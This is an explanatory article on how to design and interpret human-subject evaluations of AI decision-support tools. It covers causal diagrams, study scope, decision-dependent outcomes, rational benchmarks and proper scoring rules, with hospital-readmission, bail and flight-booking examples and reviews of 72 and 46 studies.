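# Specifying study designs for human evaluation of AI decision support

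## The decision and outcome process

A decision-support system is an AI system whose output informs a decision that a person makes or helps make. Judges in many American courts read a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that more than 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use these scores. Hospital doctors receive alerts about patients who may be developing sepsis, and caseworkers consult a score when they allocate scarce housing. A human evaluation of a decision-support system studies what happens to the decisions, and to the people they concern, when the decision-maker has the system's output.

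Developers most often test such a system without a decision-maker, by running the model on past cases with known outcomes and measuring how well its predictions match. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* for a model meant to help discharge nurses at a hospital in Taiwan. They fitted the model to discharges from 2017 and tested it on 21,081 from 2018. Given one patient who came back within 30 days and one who did not, the model ranked the returning patient higher about 82% of the time. Nurses did not see the scores and no patient's care changed, so this figure measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk.

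An evaluation with people adds the steps between a prediction and its consequences. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that in medicine the doctor receives the alert but the patient has the outcome. Any benefit therefore depends on what the doctor does, and a trial that finds none may reflect poor advice, or good advice in a form that doctors could not use. Sometimes the person disregards the system. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for recommending employment programmes to jobseekers, which the caseworkers largely ignored. Conversely, a weak model might in principle improve outcomes because its presence makes decisions more consistent.

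These evaluations primarily compare decisions made with the AI's output to decisions made without it. Some studies also score the model by itself to see whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone, a result researchers call complementarity.

### An example: the follow-up programme

In an invented example, a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and runs a follow-up programme with 100 places. For 30 days after discharge, staff phone each enrolled patient every week, check the medicines and make one home visit. A discharge nurse decides who gets a place, helped by a model that predicts each patient's risk of readmission within 30 days. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) devised the letters in the table to describe decisions of this kind in *Ground(less) Truth*.

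| Symbol | Name | In the follow-up programme |
|---|---|---|
| X | Observed features | What the hospital record supplies to the model: age, diagnosis, length of stay |
| Z | Model unobservables | What the nurse learns at the bedside: the patient lives alone, or cannot say what the new tablets are for |
| D_A | Model's output | The predicted risk of readmission |
| D_H | Human judgment | The nurse's own view of whether the patient needs the programme |
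| D | Final decision | Enrolled (1) or not enrolled (0) |
| Y | Proxy outcome | A readmission recorded at this hospital within 30 days |
| Y* | Target outcome | Avoidable deterioration after discharge |

The line between X and Z depends on the system, because a fact moves from Z to X once the model receives it. Po and colleagues' model received five features, namely age band, sex, length of stay, broad diagnosis group and discharge destination. It received nothing about caregiver capacity or health literacy, both of which a nurse might notice in a short conversation. Noticing them may not lead to better predictions, however. In *Predicting hospital readmission risk*, Walji, McIsaac and colleagues (2021) asked family doctors in Toronto to rate the readmission risk of their own recently discharged patients, and compared the ratings with a simple score that combines length of stay, urgency of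 admission, other illnesses and emergency visits. On the ranking measure used above, where chance gives 50%, the doctors reached 57% and the score reached 65%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study gives no sign that doctors who had known their patients for a long time predicted readmission better than the score did.

D_H is the judgment the nurse would reach without the score. Hospital records usually contain only the final decision D. A researcher who wants D_H must therefore either ask for it, usually by having the nurse commit to an answer before seeing the score, or observe some decisions that nurses make without a score.

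Y is easy to count, but Y* requires a judgment about whether the readmission was preventable. Shao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data*, built a model from the records of a Shanghai hospital. They counted every return to that hospital within 30 days, including planned ones, because the database did not reliably mark them. Kurapati, Bousserhane and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Perspectives on 30-Day Hospital Readmission Reviews*, had five hospital doctors review 481 readmissions in New York, excluding scheduled procedures and chemotherapy. The doctors classed 133 of them (28%) as preventable. The most common cause of readmission was a new illness or other process unrelated to the first stay, which a follow-up call would not have prevented. Reviewers judge preventability differently, and earlier estimates of the preventable share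 range from 5% to 79%.

Y also misses cases. If a patient deteriorates and goes to another hospital, the first hospital's count does not include the readmission. *Is the Readmission Rate a Valid Quality Indicator?* links this problem to the concentration of complex surgery in large centres, whose patients often return to a local hospital when complications develop. Y also omits patients who never reach a hospital. In the Taiwanese data, 128 people died within 30 days without a recorded readmission, and the main analysis counted them as not readmitted. Excluding them made little difference to that model's measured accuracy, but each of these deaths could be an event that the programme is meant to prevent.

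### The causal diagram

A causal diagram is a drawing of which variables affect which. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Arrows have one head, and no chain of them may lead back to its starting point. The diagram describes the process itself, whatever data anyone has collected, so it can include variables that nobody measured, as *Causal evidence in health decision making* explains. This is why Z and Y* can appear in it. For the follow-up programme the arrows are these:

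- X → D_A. The model computes the risk from the hospital record.
- X → D_H and Z → D_H. The nurse reads the record and also talks to the patient.
- D_H → D and D_A → D. The nurse's own judgment and the score both shape the enrolment decision.
- D → Y*. The calls and the visit can prevent a deterioration.
- Y* → Y. A patient who deteriorates may return to this hospital, which then records a readmission.
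- D → Y. Enrolment can also change the record by itself, for example when a cautious caller sends a stable patient back for a night of observation.
- X → Y* and Z → Y*. Diagnosis and home circumstances affect who deteriorates.
- X → Y and Z → Y. They also affect who returns for other reasons, or goes elsewhere. A patient staying with a daughter in another town will probably use the hospital there.

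Guerdan and colleagues' general diagram does not specify the direction of the last two sets of arrows, because the direction varies between fields. For example, an undiagnosed disease may cause a test result in the record.

Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a stronger claim than drawing one. *Causal Diagrams* says that one variable affects another if changing the first would change the second for at least one individual. An arrow may therefore mean only that the researcher is unwilling to rule out an effect. If no chain of arrows leads from one variable to another, the researcher is asserting that the first has no effect on the second for anyone in the population.

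The follow-up diagram has no arrow from Z to D_A, which is easy to defend because the model has no access to the bedside conversation. The absence of an arrow from D_A directly to Y* is more doubtful. It means that a risk score can help or harm a patient only through enrolment, but a nurse who sees a high score might spend ten extra minutes explaining the medicines to a patient who is then not enrolled. Wang and Baiocchi make an assumption of this kind in their own framework, which they call full mediation, and a researcher who uses the framework has to check whether it holds on the ward.

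The diagram also has no arrows between patients, because it describes one patient at a time. But with 100 places, enrolling one patient can mean turning away another. The nurse also learns from experience, and may read the fiftieth score differently after a run of bad ones. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, of which only 51 examined whether the effect of the advice changed with repeated use or lasted after the advice was removed.

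Tracing the arrows also shows where a simple comparison will mislead. Z is a confounder, a common cause of both enrolment (through the nurse's judgment) and deterioration. If the nurse picks the patients who seem least able to cope, enrolled patients may deteriorate more often than the rest even though the programme harms none of them and helps many.

A potential outcome is the outcome a patient would have under a given decision, whether or not the nurse made that decision. Y*(1) is the patient's outcome with a place in the programme, and Y*(0) is the outcome without one. Only one of the two happens, so no one can directly observe the programme's effect on a single patient.

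Potential outcomes show how a more accurate ranking could make matters worse. Suppose that the nurse, working alone, would choose 80 of the 100 patients whom the model ranks highest. Following the scores exactly would then replace 20 of the nurse's choices. Of the 20 patients whom the model brings in, suppose that 12 would deteriorate without help and the programme would prevent this in 3. Of the 20 they replace, only 7 would deteriorate without help, but the programme would prevent it in 5, because these are people who live alone or misunderstand their tablets and a phone call solves the problem. The model's list contains five more patients who would deteriorate without help, so it would do better on any test of accuracy, but using it would lead to two more patients deteriorating. The numbers are invented, but Po and colleagues draw the same distinction when they say that their own model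 can identify patients who are likely to return without identifying what, if anything, would keep them well.

### Kinds of study

Researchers study this process in four main ways. In an online experiment, participants judge past cases whose outcomes are already on file, some with the AI's output and some without. The participants are often crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, and *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews studies in which they act as the decision-maker. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues that Guerdan and colleagues analyse, participants acted as a business-school admissions officer and forecast how applicants would later rank among their classmates. A written case study, or vignette study, presents similar material to professionals. For example, practising nurses might read twenty discharge summaries and say which patients they would enrol. In a randomised trial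 in real work, people make their usual decisions while researchers vary the advice they receive. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers had a risk score computed for every eligible defendant over 30 months and randomised whether the judge saw it; the letter T stands for this kind of random assignment. Finally, researchers can use existing records to study a change that has already taken place. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky court records from before and after a 2011 law that required judges to give more weight to a risk score.

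Most randomised trials use artificial settings. In the review by Wang and Baiocchi, which covers papers from January 2023 to June 2026, 206 of the 274 trials took place in a laboratory or used vignettes, and 68 took place in real work. Slightly more than half concerned medicine. These proportions are best treated as approximate, because an AI tool searched for and screened the papers and one person checked the extracted data.

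In the follow-up programme, each kind of study would cover a different part of the diagram. Crowd workers reading old discharge summaries see X and D_A, but they cannot observe the patient at the bedside, and their decisions cannot change the outcome. A trial on the ward includes both bedside observation and the effects of decisions, though its data would probably still record readmissions at one hospital rather than avoidable deterioration. Records cover thousands of real decisions but rarely show what the nurse thought before seeing the score, and some decisions leave the outcome unrecorded, a problem known as selective labels. Guerdan and colleagues found that most of the 72 experiments they reviewed covered only one narrow part of the process. The practical question is what such a study can still establish.

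## Study scope: which parts of the process a study covers

An experiment supports conclusions only about the parts of the process it covered. Its study scope is the set of variables and causal links the researchers varied or measured. Guerdan and colleagues call this the "sub-region of focus" and identify it from an experiment's published description. They then classify the outcome by whether the AI-informed decision can affect it.

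### Listing the variables and links

Few papers state their scope, so a reader has to infer it from the task, the experimental conditions and how the researchers scored the answers. The table lists the rules Guerdan and colleagues follow in their readings, with an example of each from the follow-up programme.

| Part of the process | In scope when the researchers... | In the follow-up programme |
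|---|---|---|
| X | state which features the model and the participants receive | Nurses and model both have age, diagnosis and length of stay |
| D | change the advice, its presentation or what participants know about it, and record the decisions | Half of the nurses see the risk score |
| Y | score answers against a recorded outcome | Readmission to this hospital within 30 days |
| Z | give participants information that the model lacks, or study its effect | Nurses also read a note of the bedside conversation |
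| Y* | examine other ways to define or measure the outcome | Doctors judge which readmissions were avoidable |
| D → Y, Y* | examine how decisions change outcomes | Researchers compare similar patients with and without a place |

Suppose forty nurses each read twenty old discharge summaries, half of them with the risk score, and mark the patients they would enrol. The researchers count an answer as right if the nurse marks a patient who was later readmitted, or passes over one who was not. The scope is X, D and Y. Including bedside notes with the summaries would add Z to the scope, and asking doctors which readmissions were avoidable would add Y*. No change to the nurses' task could add the effect of enrolment, because these patients went home long ago.

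### Decision-dependent and decision-independent outcomes

An outcome is decision-dependent if the decision can change it or keep anyone from observing it. For example, enrolling a patient in a care programme can prevent a readmission. If a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether the defendant would have returned for trial. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, participants estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture. That number is decision-independent because the estimates can't change it.

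Measurement error can affect both kinds of outcome. Guerdan and colleagues list four other problems that arise only when the outcome is decision-dependent. Past decisions may have changed the outcomes, left some of them unrecorded, or favoured some groups of cases over others. The decision-makers may also have used information that predicts the outcome but is missing from the data.

Guerdan and colleagues use "decision-dependent" to describe the process that produced the data, not the experiment. For example, someone decided in 1998 whether to release a defendant who had been arrested, and that decision shaped what his file now contains. If the term described the experiment, every laboratory study of past cases would be decision-independent, because a crowd worker who predicts today that the defendant will miss his trial cannot change whether he did.

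An old decision can affect a new experiment. Suppose the hospital enrolled 100 patients last March, 40 of whom would have come back without the programme, and the phone calls kept 15 of those 40 at home. The file would show 25 readmissions. If a nurse in a laboratory study correctly recognised the other 15 as needing help, those answers would be marked wrong because the calls had prevented the readmissions.

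In the Dane County trial, the judge made real decisions between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and this choice could affect whether the arrested person went free (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). An outcome that is independent of decisions in a study's data can still depend on them when the system is in use. Guerdan and colleagues classify house prices as decision-independent in an experiment where participants guessed past sale prices, but they accept that an estimate published by an online platform might influence a house's sale price.

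### The review of 72 studies

Guerdan and colleagues applied this method to experiments that another group had largely collected. For *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), Lai, Chen and colleagues searched the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of seven conferences on human-computer interaction, fairness and language processing, followed up references and added papers they already knew. They kept papers that evaluated something with human participants, involved a decision task and focused on the person deciding. These criteria reduced more than 130 papers to more than 80, although their abstract gives the total as over 100. Guerdan and colleagues added 2022 papers from the same venues and some recent preprints, then removed studies of language tasks and others that did not involve prediction, which left 72.

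In 66 of the 72 studies (92%), the researchers changed something about the joint decision, such as the explanation that accompanied the advice, and used only the observed features X and one proxy outcome Y. According to Guerdan and colleagues, a study with this scope makes three assumptions:

- **The proxy equals the target.** In the follow-up programme, a readmission to this hospital would have to be the same thing as avoidable deterioration.
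- **There are no model unobservables.** The nurse would have to know nothing about the patient that the model does not.
- **Decisions do not affect outcomes.** A place in the programme would have to make no difference to whether the patient comes back.

All three are false for the follow-up programme. They are much more plausible for the jellybeans, where the count is exact, everyone sees the same picture and guesses don't change the answer.

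The other six studies each went beyond this scope in one respect. Hemmer and colleagues and Holstein and colleagues each studied model unobservables by asking people to predict house prices with information the model lacked. Gordon and colleagues studied measurement error in ratings of toxic online comments. In their study, moderators from Discord, Twitch and Reddit chose whose ratings a model should count, so they helped build a model rather than making decisions with its advice. Peng and colleagues studied selection bias in hiring, where candidates' features affect who gets chosen. Fogliato and colleagues and Green and Chen (2021) each studied court decisions and omitted payoffs, which are considerations besides the predicted risk that matter to a judge, such as the value of a defendant's freedom.

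None of the 72 studies experimentally varied how decisions affect outcomes, and none examined several of these problems together. This finding applies to the sample, which came mainly from computing conferences. Researchers elsewhere had already begun to study real decisions. For example, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) concerns a pretrial risk score and was public two years before the review period ended, but it is not among the six exceptions.

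The figure of 66 out of 72 describes research up to 2022, and two later reviews do not show whether the proportion has changed since. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, that measured whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers must label each piece of advice right or wrong, so all 22 experiments depended on some agreed answer. Raees and Papangelis recorded the measures used, the participants' expertise, whether the AI was real or simulated, and whether people answered before seeing its advice, but not whether a study covered Z, Y* or the effects of decisions. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed far more trials, but they asked how the effect of advice changes with repeated use.

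### Three studies in detail

**Admissions forecasts.** In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory did the admissions task, using the application data of real past students. They forecast a class rank that gave equal weight to grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the student's employer at graduation, and promotions and raises over the next two years. A statistical model built from the same data also made forecasts.

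Three groups first worked through 15 practice cases. One group saw the model's forecasts beside the true ranks, another saw their own, and the third saw both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.53 with the true ranks across the studies that used this task, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts.

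Guerdan and colleagues read the scope of Dietvorst and colleagues' study as X, D and Y. They include D because the groups differed in what they knew about the two forecasters. They leave out Z because Dietvorst and colleagues did not examine any information that an admissions officer might have and a model might lack, such as an applicant's demeanour. They leave out Y* because the study used only one definition of success. The outcome is decision-dependent, since only admitted students have a class rank. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that the findings are most likely to carry over to other decision-dependent tasks, such as loan approval and hiring.

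This reading covers only one of the two tasks in the paper. In two of the five studies, a total of 1,446 online participants ranked American states by how many airline passengers departed from them in 2011. That outcome is decision-independent, and again the people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. The classification therefore applies to each task rather than to the whole paper. The main effect appeared with both kinds of outcome, which is unsurprising because participants in both tasks saw forecasts next to true values, and how those values came about did not affect what they saw.

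The history does matter for the claim that the model forecast better than people, because the correlations of 0.53 and 0.16 describe only students who got in. An admissions officer also has to judge applicants the school will reject, and we cannot tell from the data how well either the model or a person would forecast for them.

**Income prediction.** *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see its confidence. In the main experiment, 72 crowd workers guessed whether people in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight attributes including age, occupation and years of education. After each guess, they received some information about the model and chose between their own answer and the model's.

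Participants who saw the confidence figure chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model tended to find the same cases difficult, so the participants could add little where the model was unsure. On their own, the participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, on cases chosen to include many uncertain ones.

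Guerdan and colleagues again read the scope as X, D and Y, and classify the outcome as decision-independent because the participants' guesses don't change anyone's income. They leave out Z on the grounds that the participants and the model had the same eight attributes, but that was true for only half of the participants. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model without marital status and assigned 36 people to work with it. These participants still saw marital status, labeled as extra information for them.

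Zhang and colleagues thus varied a model unobservable, marital status. Withholding it from the model made no significant difference to how often people chose the model's answer, but this was a weak test of the effect of extra information. Removing marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so it added little to the other seven attributes.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) compared six ways of making a prediction with or without a risk score. They recruited 1,156 crowd workers for a bail task and 732 for a lending task. Each person read 40 short profiles and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to be rearrested or miss the trial, or how likely each borrower was to default.

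One group saw no score and another saw the score as a number. The other four groups saw the score with one addition or change:

- The form already had the score filled in as the answer.
- Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the score, and could then revise it.
- An explanation listed the features that had pushed the score up or down.
- After each estimate, participants learned what had actually happened.

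Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the estimated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An estimate of 30% for a defendant who then missed the trial earns 1 − (0.3 − 1)² = 0.51. In the bail task, people who did not see the model's estimate averaged 0.750, and people who saw it as a number averaged 0.774. People who gave their own estimate before seeing the model's averaged 0.782 after revising theirs. The model alone averaged 0.803.

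Guerdan and colleagues again read the scope as X, D and Y, with decision-dependent outcomes in both tasks, because the data record outcomes only for people whom a court released or a lender accepted. Green and Chen started with records of 151,461 people arrested for felonies and kept 47,141. They dropped everyone who had stayed in jail until trial, because there was no way to know what those people would have done if released. They also dropped incomplete records, minors, and defendants whose recorded race was neither black nor white. The lending data contained only loans that a company had issued, and Green and Chen kept the 206,913 that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on. Their averages therefore leave out predictions about people whom courts detain or lenders refuse, whom a risk score in use would also have to cover.

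The listed scope is incomplete here too. The bail profiles stated each defendant's race and gender, which the model did not receive, so both count as Z. Green and Chen showed both to every participant in that task, but they did measure how the response to the score differed by the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, participants who saw it as a number gave estimates 50% of the way from the unaided estimate to the score for black defendants, and 12% of the way for white defendants. The black defendants in the sample also had more prior arrests on average, so race itself may not account for the whole difference.

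Moving both papers out of the narrow group would reduce it from 66 to 64 of the 72 studies, or from 92% to 89%, so the overall finding would stand. Guerdan and colleagues also say that they list only the primary variables and links in each study, and a reader could reasonably regard marital status and race as secondary in these two studies. But their account of the income experiment contains a factual mistake, and anyone who uses the method should check a paper's experimental conditions as well as its main research question.

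### Limits of the method

The list of variables depends on what researchers chose to report. Most of the papers in the review do not discuss measurement error, unobservables or the effects of past decisions, so Guerdan and colleagues had to infer the type of outcome from how the data arose. Participants may also know things that no paper mentions. For example, a crowd worker who has been through a bail hearing has knowledge that the model lacks.

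The method also represents the decision itself in little detail. All six of Green and Chen's conditions fall under D, although asking for a person's own estimate first and showing past outcomes had opposite effects. Guerdan and colleagues deliberately left out the details of training and workflow to concentrate on outcomes, and they suggest that other researchers could draw a more detailed diagram of the decision.

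The framework covers models that predict a future event, a fact or a human rating, but not generative models, which produce text or images. If a system drafts a discharge plan for the nurse to edit, there may be no single recorded outcome that corresponds to the draft, and the symbol Y has no obvious meaning.

The framework also leaves out sequential decisions, in which one case affects the next. These effects can matter even in a short online experiment. In Green and Chen's bail task, people who gave their own estimate before seeing a score did better on that unaided estimate (0.772) than people who never saw a score (0.750), apparently because they had learned from the scores on earlier cases. But when participants learned the true outcomes, many moved towards estimates of 0% or 100% after the first case and became less accurate.

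Such changes could be larger over months of real work. Wang and Baiocchi model a decision-maker who agrees with an algorithm more often the longer they use it. In this model, if the algorithm does better than guessing, a trial that randomises the advice separately for each decision underestimates the algorithm's effect, and the error grows the longer the trial runs.

### When a narrow scope is enough

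A narrow scope is often a deliberate and sensible choice, because it lets an experiment isolate one link in the process. Park and colleagues tested whether people judge better when advice arrives after a delay. Jellybeans suited that question because the right answer was certain, and a disputed answer would have made the delay's effect harder to see. Lai and colleagues make the same case for artificial tasks in general, but warn that the results may not carry over to real applications.

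How much the three assumptions matter depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. Random assignment can show whether people follow a model more often when they see its confidence. That question is about D, so a few errors in the census incomes would make little difference. Judging whether people decide better requires a right answer, so the choice of Y matters.

Even then, a modest conclusion may need none of the three assumptions. Green and Chen found that people who gave their own estimate first made better predictions of rearrest and missed trials among released defendants. This finding concerns recorded outcomes in a particular set of cases. The much stronger claim that the same procedure would improve bail decisions would require evidence that the recorded outcomes measure what a judge should care about, that judges would use the score in the same way when they have more information,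 and that the results hold for defendants who might otherwise stay in jail.

A narrow scope makes it especially hard for researchers to interpret people's refusals to follow advice. In studies of deployed systems, some staff seemed to rely on a model too little, partly because it predicted something other than what they were trying to achieve. Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment that tested how to distinguish this justified scepticism from mere dislike of algorithms.

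In the follow-up programme, a nurse might override the model and enrol a patient with a low risk score, who then does not return to the hospital. A study that covers only X, D and Y would score the nurse's decision against Y and record a mistake, even if the phone calls had kept the patient well or the patient had gone to another hospital.

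## The decision problem given to participants

A researcher can call a nurse's decision a mistake only if the nurse had enough information to choose better and knew what the researchers would count as better. A record of what happened to the patient is not enough. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, apply this standard to experiments by asking whether a perfectly rational participant, who reads everything on the screen correctly, could work out the best response from what the researchers provided. If not, the experiment cannot show that real participants decided badly.

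### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues take their definition of a decision problem from statistical decision theory and information economics. Their main example is a person who uses a model's predictions of delays to decide whether to book a flight.

| Part | Symbol | Meaning | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | θ | What is uncertain when the person decides | The flight is late (1) or on time (0) |
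| Signal | v | What the person sees about the case | Route, airline, recent delays, the model's prediction |
| Joint distribution | π(v, θ) | How often each signal occurs together with each state | How often flights with these features and this prediction run late |
| Action | a | The responses open to the person | Book (1) or do not book (0) |
| Scoring rule | S(a, θ) | The score for each action in each state | Points or dollars |

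In most studies of decision support, the state is a proxy outcome, such as a recorded readmission, and the action is the final decision D.

Before looking at a particular flight, a rational participant starts from the prior, which is the overall share of flights that run late. The signal then changes that belief according to Bayes' rule:

q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′), summing over every possible state θ′

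The top line is how often this signal occurs together with state θ, and the bottom line is how often the signal occurs at all. If the model flags 26 of every 100 flights as late and 8 of those 26 do run late, then a flagged flight has a probability of 8/26, or 31%, of being late. The best action is the one with the highest expected score under this belief:

best action = the a that maximises Σ q(θ) S(a, θ), summing over the states θ

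The rational benchmark is the expected score of someone who always takes that action.

Researchers can rarely explain the whole joint distribution to participants, so they may show them a sample of past flights with predictions and outcomes, and calculate the benchmark from that sample. If the signal gives the probability of each state directly, as a chart of possible outcomes can, participants need no separate information about the prior.

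### The flight example

Hullman and colleagues score the choices as follows:

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Do not book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Let q be the probability that the flight is late. Booking has an expected score of 0.5(1 − q) − q, which is 0.5 − 1.5q. Not booking has an expected score of −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q, which is −0.5 + 1.3q. The two are equal when 2.8q = 1, so booking is better when q is below about 0.36.

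If a flight has a 40% chance of running late, booking it would score −0.10 on average and not booking it would score 0.02, so the participant should turn it down even though it will probably be on time. A researcher who judges that choice by the outcome will record a mistake six times out of ten. Hullman and colleagues similarly point out that taking an umbrella when the forecast justifies it is not a bad decision just because the day turns out dry.

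### Why the model's accuracy is not enough

Suppose researchers tell participants only that the model's predictions are correct for 80% of flights, and the model predicts that a particular flight will be late. Each of the four invented models below is correct for 80 flights in every 100.

| Model | Late flights per 100 | Late and flagged | On time but flagged | Chance that a flagged flight is late | Best choice for a flagged flight |
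|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | Do not book |
| B | 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% | Book |
| C | 15 | 15 | 20 | 43% | Do not book |
| D | 15 | 5 | 10 | 33% | Book |

The participant cannot tell from the accuracy figure which of these models is giving the advice. Knowing the share of late flights too would not be enough to distinguish models C and D, which have the same share and differ only in the kinds of errors they make.

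The joint distribution also determines what an experiment can detect. With model A, the best policy is to book unflagged flights and turn down flagged ones, which earns an average of 0.37 points per flight. Without the predictions, the best policy is never to book, which earns an average of 0.15, so the predictions are worth 0.22 points per flight. Model B's predictions are worth nothing, because booking is the best choice whether or not the model flags the flight. An experiment with model B could never show that people gain from using its predictions well, however many people took part. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend simulating a rational participant before recruiting real ones.

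They also recommend comparing participants' scores with the best attainable score, which few of the studies they examined did. With model A, the best attainable score is 0.37, whereas someone who knew every outcome in advance would average 0.65. Researchers who use perfect accuracy as the standard therefore count an unavoidable shortfall of 0.28 as participants' error.

Showing participants the model's confidence in each prediction can help if they know what the figure means. In a longer version of the example, each participant starts with $10, decides whether to book each of 20 flights, and loses $0.50 for each wrong choice. Both kinds of error cost the same, so the participant should book any flight that is more likely than not to be on time. The screen shows the prediction and "the model's confidence in its prediction". Hullman and colleagues object that this figure is the chance that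 the model is right given only the flight's features, not given both the features and the prediction.

Their objection needs a qualification, because the two probabilities are equal if a model always makes the same prediction from the same features. But researchers usually check confidence figures by averaging over many cases, and an average can hide differences in accuracy between predictions. Suppose 100 flights each carry a confidence figure of 80%. The model predicts that 20 will be late and is correct for 8 of them, and it predicts that the other 80 will be on time and is correct for 72. It is correct for 80 flights in total, which matches the confidence figure, yet a flight that it calls late "with 80% confidence" is late only 40% of the time, so the participant should book it. To fix this, Hullman and colleagues propose showing the probability that this particular prediction is right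 for this flight, and describing it in those terms.

### Sources of loss

When researchers have specified the whole problem, they can ask why a participant scored below the rational benchmark. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four losses, one for each step of the reasoning:

- **Prior loss:** the participant starts with the wrong idea of how common delays are, for example by assuming that half of all flights run late when only 10% do.
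- **Receiver loss:** the participant misreads the display, perhaps taking a bar that shows 60% for one that shows 80%.
- **Updating loss:** the participant combines the information wrongly. With model B, this could be someone who knows that delays are rare but still believes that a flagged flight has an 80% chance of being late.
- **Optimisation loss:** the participant has the right belief but picks the wrong action, such as booking a flight with a 40% chance of delay because it will probably be on time. Slips caused by tiredness also count here.

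Misunderstanding the task is a fifth possibility, and it can add to any of these losses. A participant who has not noticed that turning down an on-time flight loses half a point will turn down too many flights, and researchers cannot tell from the choices alone whether the participant missed this rule or had a mistaken belief about delays. Any test for one kind of loss therefore also tests whether participants understood the task.

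Researchers need extra measurements to separate the losses. They can ask participants to estimate the probability before making a decision, which helps to distinguish a wrong belief from a wrong action. They can also treat people's decisions as a signal and calculate how well a rational person could score from seeing only those decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports such a calculation for an experiment in which one of the cues was a flickering face. On a scale where 0% is the value of no information and 100% is the value of all of it, the AI's predictions were worth about 65%. People's decisions were worth about 15% when they worked unaided and about 30% when they could see the predictions.

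### Scoring rules

The scoring rule determines what researchers can infer from a participant's action. Under the flight rule, a rational participant who books a flight thinks that a delay is less than 36% likely. If every correct choice earned one point, the threshold would be 50%. Researchers who pay by the flight rule but report plain accuracy will mark participants down for following the payment rule on every flight with a 36% to 50% chance of delay. A flat fee is an extreme case because it pays the same for every answer, including a random one.

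Hullman and colleagues allow one exception to the requirement to use a single rule throughout. Researchers can ask for a probability and pay by a proper scoring rule, under which an honest report earns the highest expected score. Green and Chen's rule for scoring estimates, 1 − (p − y)², is proper. A person who believes an event has probability q and reports p expects to earn 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p², which is highest when p = q.

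Subtracting the plain distance instead, as in 1 − |p − y|, would reward dishonesty. Someone who believes a delay is 30% likely would expect a score of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is highest when they report 0%. Once researchers have honest probabilities, they can apply a different rule to them, for example by treating every report below 36% as a decision to book.

### The review of 46 studies

Hullman and colleagues applied their test to 46 studies sampled from Lai and colleagues' collection, which Guerdan and colleagues also used as the starting point for their review. Seven of the 46 were about things like perceived fairness or taste in films, which have no right answer to score against. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying on the AI too much.

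| Of the 39 studies | Yes | In part | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did participants have enough information to find the best response? | 7 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| Did researchers score responses by the rule they used to pay participants? | 7 | 1 | 25 | 6 |

Ten of the 39 studies (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Hullman and colleagues say that over 70% failed "at best", but that figure counts the four unclear papers as failures. Only 64% definitely failed.

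The appendix lists how each study was coded. Only four of the 39 studies pass both tests in full, and one of those four paid participants a flat fee. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that researchers who pay a flat fee must use some other rule to draw their conclusions. At least 14 of the 39 studies paid a flat fee in all or most conditions.

Some studies gave participants information that was complete but wrong for the task. Most often, researchers stated the model's accuracy on one set of cases and then showed participants cases on which its accuracy was different. Participants who learned the outcome after each decision could see the contradiction, and nobody can tell whether they relied on the stated accuracy or the accuracy they observed.

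Park and colleagues' study of slow algorithms, which used the jellybean task, also gave participants an incomplete decision problem. Its outcome satisfies all three assumptions of a narrow scope, but participants received a flat fee and, according to the coding, too little information to work out a best response.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Two of the authors divided up the papers and discussed only the difficult ones, so most papers had only one coder. In a blog post about an earlier version, Jessica Hullman reported that 6 of 35 studies passed. That count excluded 11 of the 46 studies rather than 7, some of them because their purpose was only descriptive. In both counts, about a quarter or less of the studies passed.

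### What an underspecified study can show

Random assignment can show a causal effect even when the decision problem is incomplete. Suppose researchers give participants no prior and no scoring rule, and the group that sees the AI's advice is more accurate. Hullman and colleagues accept that the study shows that the advice improved accuracy. They reject the further claim that people without the AI decide badly or with bias, because the researchers would be judging those participants by information they never had.

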